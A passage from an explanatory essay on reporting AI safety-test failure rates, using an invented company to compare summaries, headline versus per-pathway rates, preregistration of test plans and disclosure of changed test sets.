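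The rates come before the counts because the three numerators are 9, 9 and 12, and a reader who focuses on them could think the pathways are about equally safe. The page should still include the counts and a note on how the company calculated the intervals. This table uses the "exact" method. The Wilson interval, another common method, gives 7.0% to 19.8% for computer use.

The severity column uses words because the company has no common scale for comparing wrong advice with lost money. Someone should fill in the column before the tests, so that nobody can lower a failure's severity rating after learning how common it is.

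### Four honest summaries

Many board members will remember only one sentence of this report. All four sentences below are accurate if the forecast is correct, but each could lead the board to a different decision.

| Summary | Decision it invites | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "The model failed in 0.3% of 10,000 tests, well below our 1% limit." | Release | Only 1% of the tests covered computer use |
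| "Computer use failed in 12% of tests, compared with 0.1% for chat and 1% for coding." | Release without computer use | The coding agent may also be above the limit |
| "We expect 2.7% of customers' tasks to fail, nearly three times our limit." | Delay | Nine tenths of those failures come from one function |
| "We tested computer use only 100 times, and its failure rate could be anywhere from 6.4% to 20%." | More tests | Even 6.4% is far above the limit |

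The first sentence is the worst guide. It describes the tests correctly, but a board will read it as a forecast for customers.

The fourth, running more tests before the decision, would waste money because the 12 failures are already reason enough to hold computer use back. More tests would be useful once engineers have changed something.

The coding agent is the pathway that needs more tests now, because its interval runs from about half to nearly twice the limit. If the agent's true failure rate is 0.7%, the company would need roughly 4,000 tests to bring the top of the interval down to about 1%.

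Delaying everything would keep chat from customers even though its whole interval is below the limit. Releasing everything except computer use would lower the combined rate to 0.33%, but the coding agent would be no safer. The evidence best supports releasing chat, holding back computer use and testing the coding agent further. An honest summary for that decision would be "Chat meets the 1% limit, computer use does not, and we can't yet tell about the coding agent."

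### One headline figure or a breakdown

A single figure helps people who have to make a yes-or-no decision. *AILuminate (2025)*, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each system one overall grade so that non-technical users can decide whether to release, buy or permit it, and also gives a grade for each hazard. A single figure also makes products easier to compare, and Bogucka and colleagues' results suggest that brevity helps readers do their work. But Bogucka and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people found a short description of an AI model easier to understand but trusted the AI slightly less.

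A headline rate also gives a company less room to pick a favourable row, which is close to Barnett's reason for wanting one measure of air safety. Suppose a company reports 20 pathways and its new version is exactly as safe as the old one. At the usual 5% significance level, each pathway has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. If the pathways are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The company could then truthfully report a significant improvement on that pathway.

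But a headline rate replaces the choice of row with a choice of weights. By changing the weights, the invented company could get any combined rate from 0.1% to 12%. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation (2026)* makes the same point about tests that mix harmful and harmless requests. A test with mostly harmless requests favours a permissive model, and one with mostly harmful requests favours a cautious model. Any single score therefore includes a judgement about how bad a missed danger is compared with a needless refusal. A hospital and a games company could reasonably disagree about this, and only a breakdown lets each apply its own judgement.

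AILuminate calibrates its grades against the best widely available systems, which helps a buyer choose between products but creates another problem for release decisions. If every product fails too often, the best could still earn a good grade, and a product's grade could drop because its competitors improved.

Companies should publish both the combined rate and the rate for each pathway. The combined rate is useful for forecasting total failures and comparing versions. Each pathway should also have its own limit, which should apply however low the combined rate is. If chat made up 95% of expected use and the other two pathways 2.5% each, the invented model's combined rate would be 0.42%, but computer use would still fail in 12% of tasks.

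### Fixing the denominator before testing

The argument over headlines matters less if the company can't choose the weights after seeing the results. Medical researchers have a similar practice called preregistration, in which they publish their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. An AI developer's plan would need to settle:

- the unit, the pathways and the number of tests on each;
- the weights for the combined rate, and where they come from;
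- what counts as a failure, including the exact instructions to any AI judge;
- what happens to crashes, refusals and tests that gave the model no chance to fail;
- the limit for each pathway, and what the company will do if a result is above it.

The plan has to cover the numerator because the wording of the judge's instructions can affect the failure rate as much as the choice of denominator. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices? (2026)* gave one AI judge 12 versions of its instructions. For DeepSeek V3, one of the models assessed, the share of responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rewording the instructions without changing their structure. A developer that tried all 12 versions and reported the lowest result could publish a failure rate almost two thirds lower than the highest result.

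If a developer worries that publishing the full plan would help people train models to pass the tests, it can publish only the rules and keep the test questions secret. A regulator or outside reviewer could hold a dated copy of the full plan and later check whether the developer followed it.

Plans also contain mistakes. Gringras preregistered the scaffolding study described earlier, then realised that one set of questions did not test a safety property. Gringras added a sycophancy benchmark in an addendum to the plan and kept the original questions as a control. After seeing the first results, Gringras also added an experiment on question formats, and labelled it exploratory even though its design was fixed before it ran. Developers can document changes in the same way. They should give a date and a reason for any change made before testing, and report the rate under both the old and new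 rules if the change comes after the results.

### Disclosing a changed test set

Test sets have to change between model versions because software goes out of date and new attacks appear. Suppose the company has since expanded its computer-use tests to 1,000. For the next version, it replaces 400 of them with harder ones.

| Tests | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 400 retired | 48 failures (12%) | Not run |
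| 600 kept | 72 failures (12%) | 48 failures (8%) |
| 400 added | 120 failures (30%) | 80 failures (20%) |
| The 1,000 tests at each version's release | 120 failures (12%) | 128 failures (12.8%) |
| The current 1,000 tests | 192 failures (19.2%) | 128 failures (12.8%) |

A reader who compared the two published reports would see the failure rate rise from 12% to 12.8%. On the current tests it fell by a third. The company can show this only because it ran the old version on the 400 added tests, which the new report should state along with the reason for the change:

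> We replaced 400 of our 1,000 computer-use tests because they relied on outdated software. On the 600 tests we kept, the failure rate fell from 12% for the previous model version to 8% for the current one. On all 1,000 current tests, it fell from 19.2% to 12.8%. The 12% in our previous report came from an easier set of tests.

If the old version is no longer available, the 600 shared tests are the only fair comparison. Before it runs the new version, the company also has to choose which tests to retire. Otherwise it could drop 40 tests that the new version failed, call them outdated and report eight failures instead of 48.

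If failures had fallen sharply on the kept tests but not on the added ones, that would suggest the developer had trained the model on the old questions. Here they fell by a third on both. A change of format needs to be disclosed even if the questions stay the same, because Gringras found that switching identical questions between multiple-choice and open-ended formats changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points.
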